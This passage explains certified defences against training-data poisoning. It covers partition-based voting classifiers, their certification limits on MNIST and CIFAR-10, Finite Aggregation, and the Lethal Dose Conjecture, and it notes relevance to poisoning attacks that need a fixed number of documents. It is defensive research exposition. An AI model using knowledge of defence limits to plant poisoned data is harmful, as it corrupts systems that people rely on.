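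The number of inserted images the method can certify against depends on how little data each classifier needs. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of its training set. A voting lead large enough to withstand 500 insertions requires at least 1,000 classifiers, so each one trained on at most 60 of the 60,000 MNIST digits. Sixty images are enough to learn to recognise many handwritten digits but far too few for photographs. Training takes little more computation than for a single model, since the parts add up to the original data, but every prediction requires running all the classifiers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the number of insertions that can be certified against by using each example to train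 several classifiers.

Because the certificate limits the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, it is useful against attacks that need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. Certifying a classifier against 250 documents would take at least 500 models, each trained on about 1/500 of the text. Voting also handles rare valid cases poorly. If only 100 training examples show some unusual case, they appear in the training data of at most 100 of 1,000 classifiers, too few to win the vote alone.

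This limitation may be partly unavoidable. The Lethal Dose Conjecture states that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones under any defence. If the conjecture is true, a training set of 50,000 images could tolerate only about ten poisoned images for a task that takes 5,000 images to learn. Partition voting with the most data-efficient classifier would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence.
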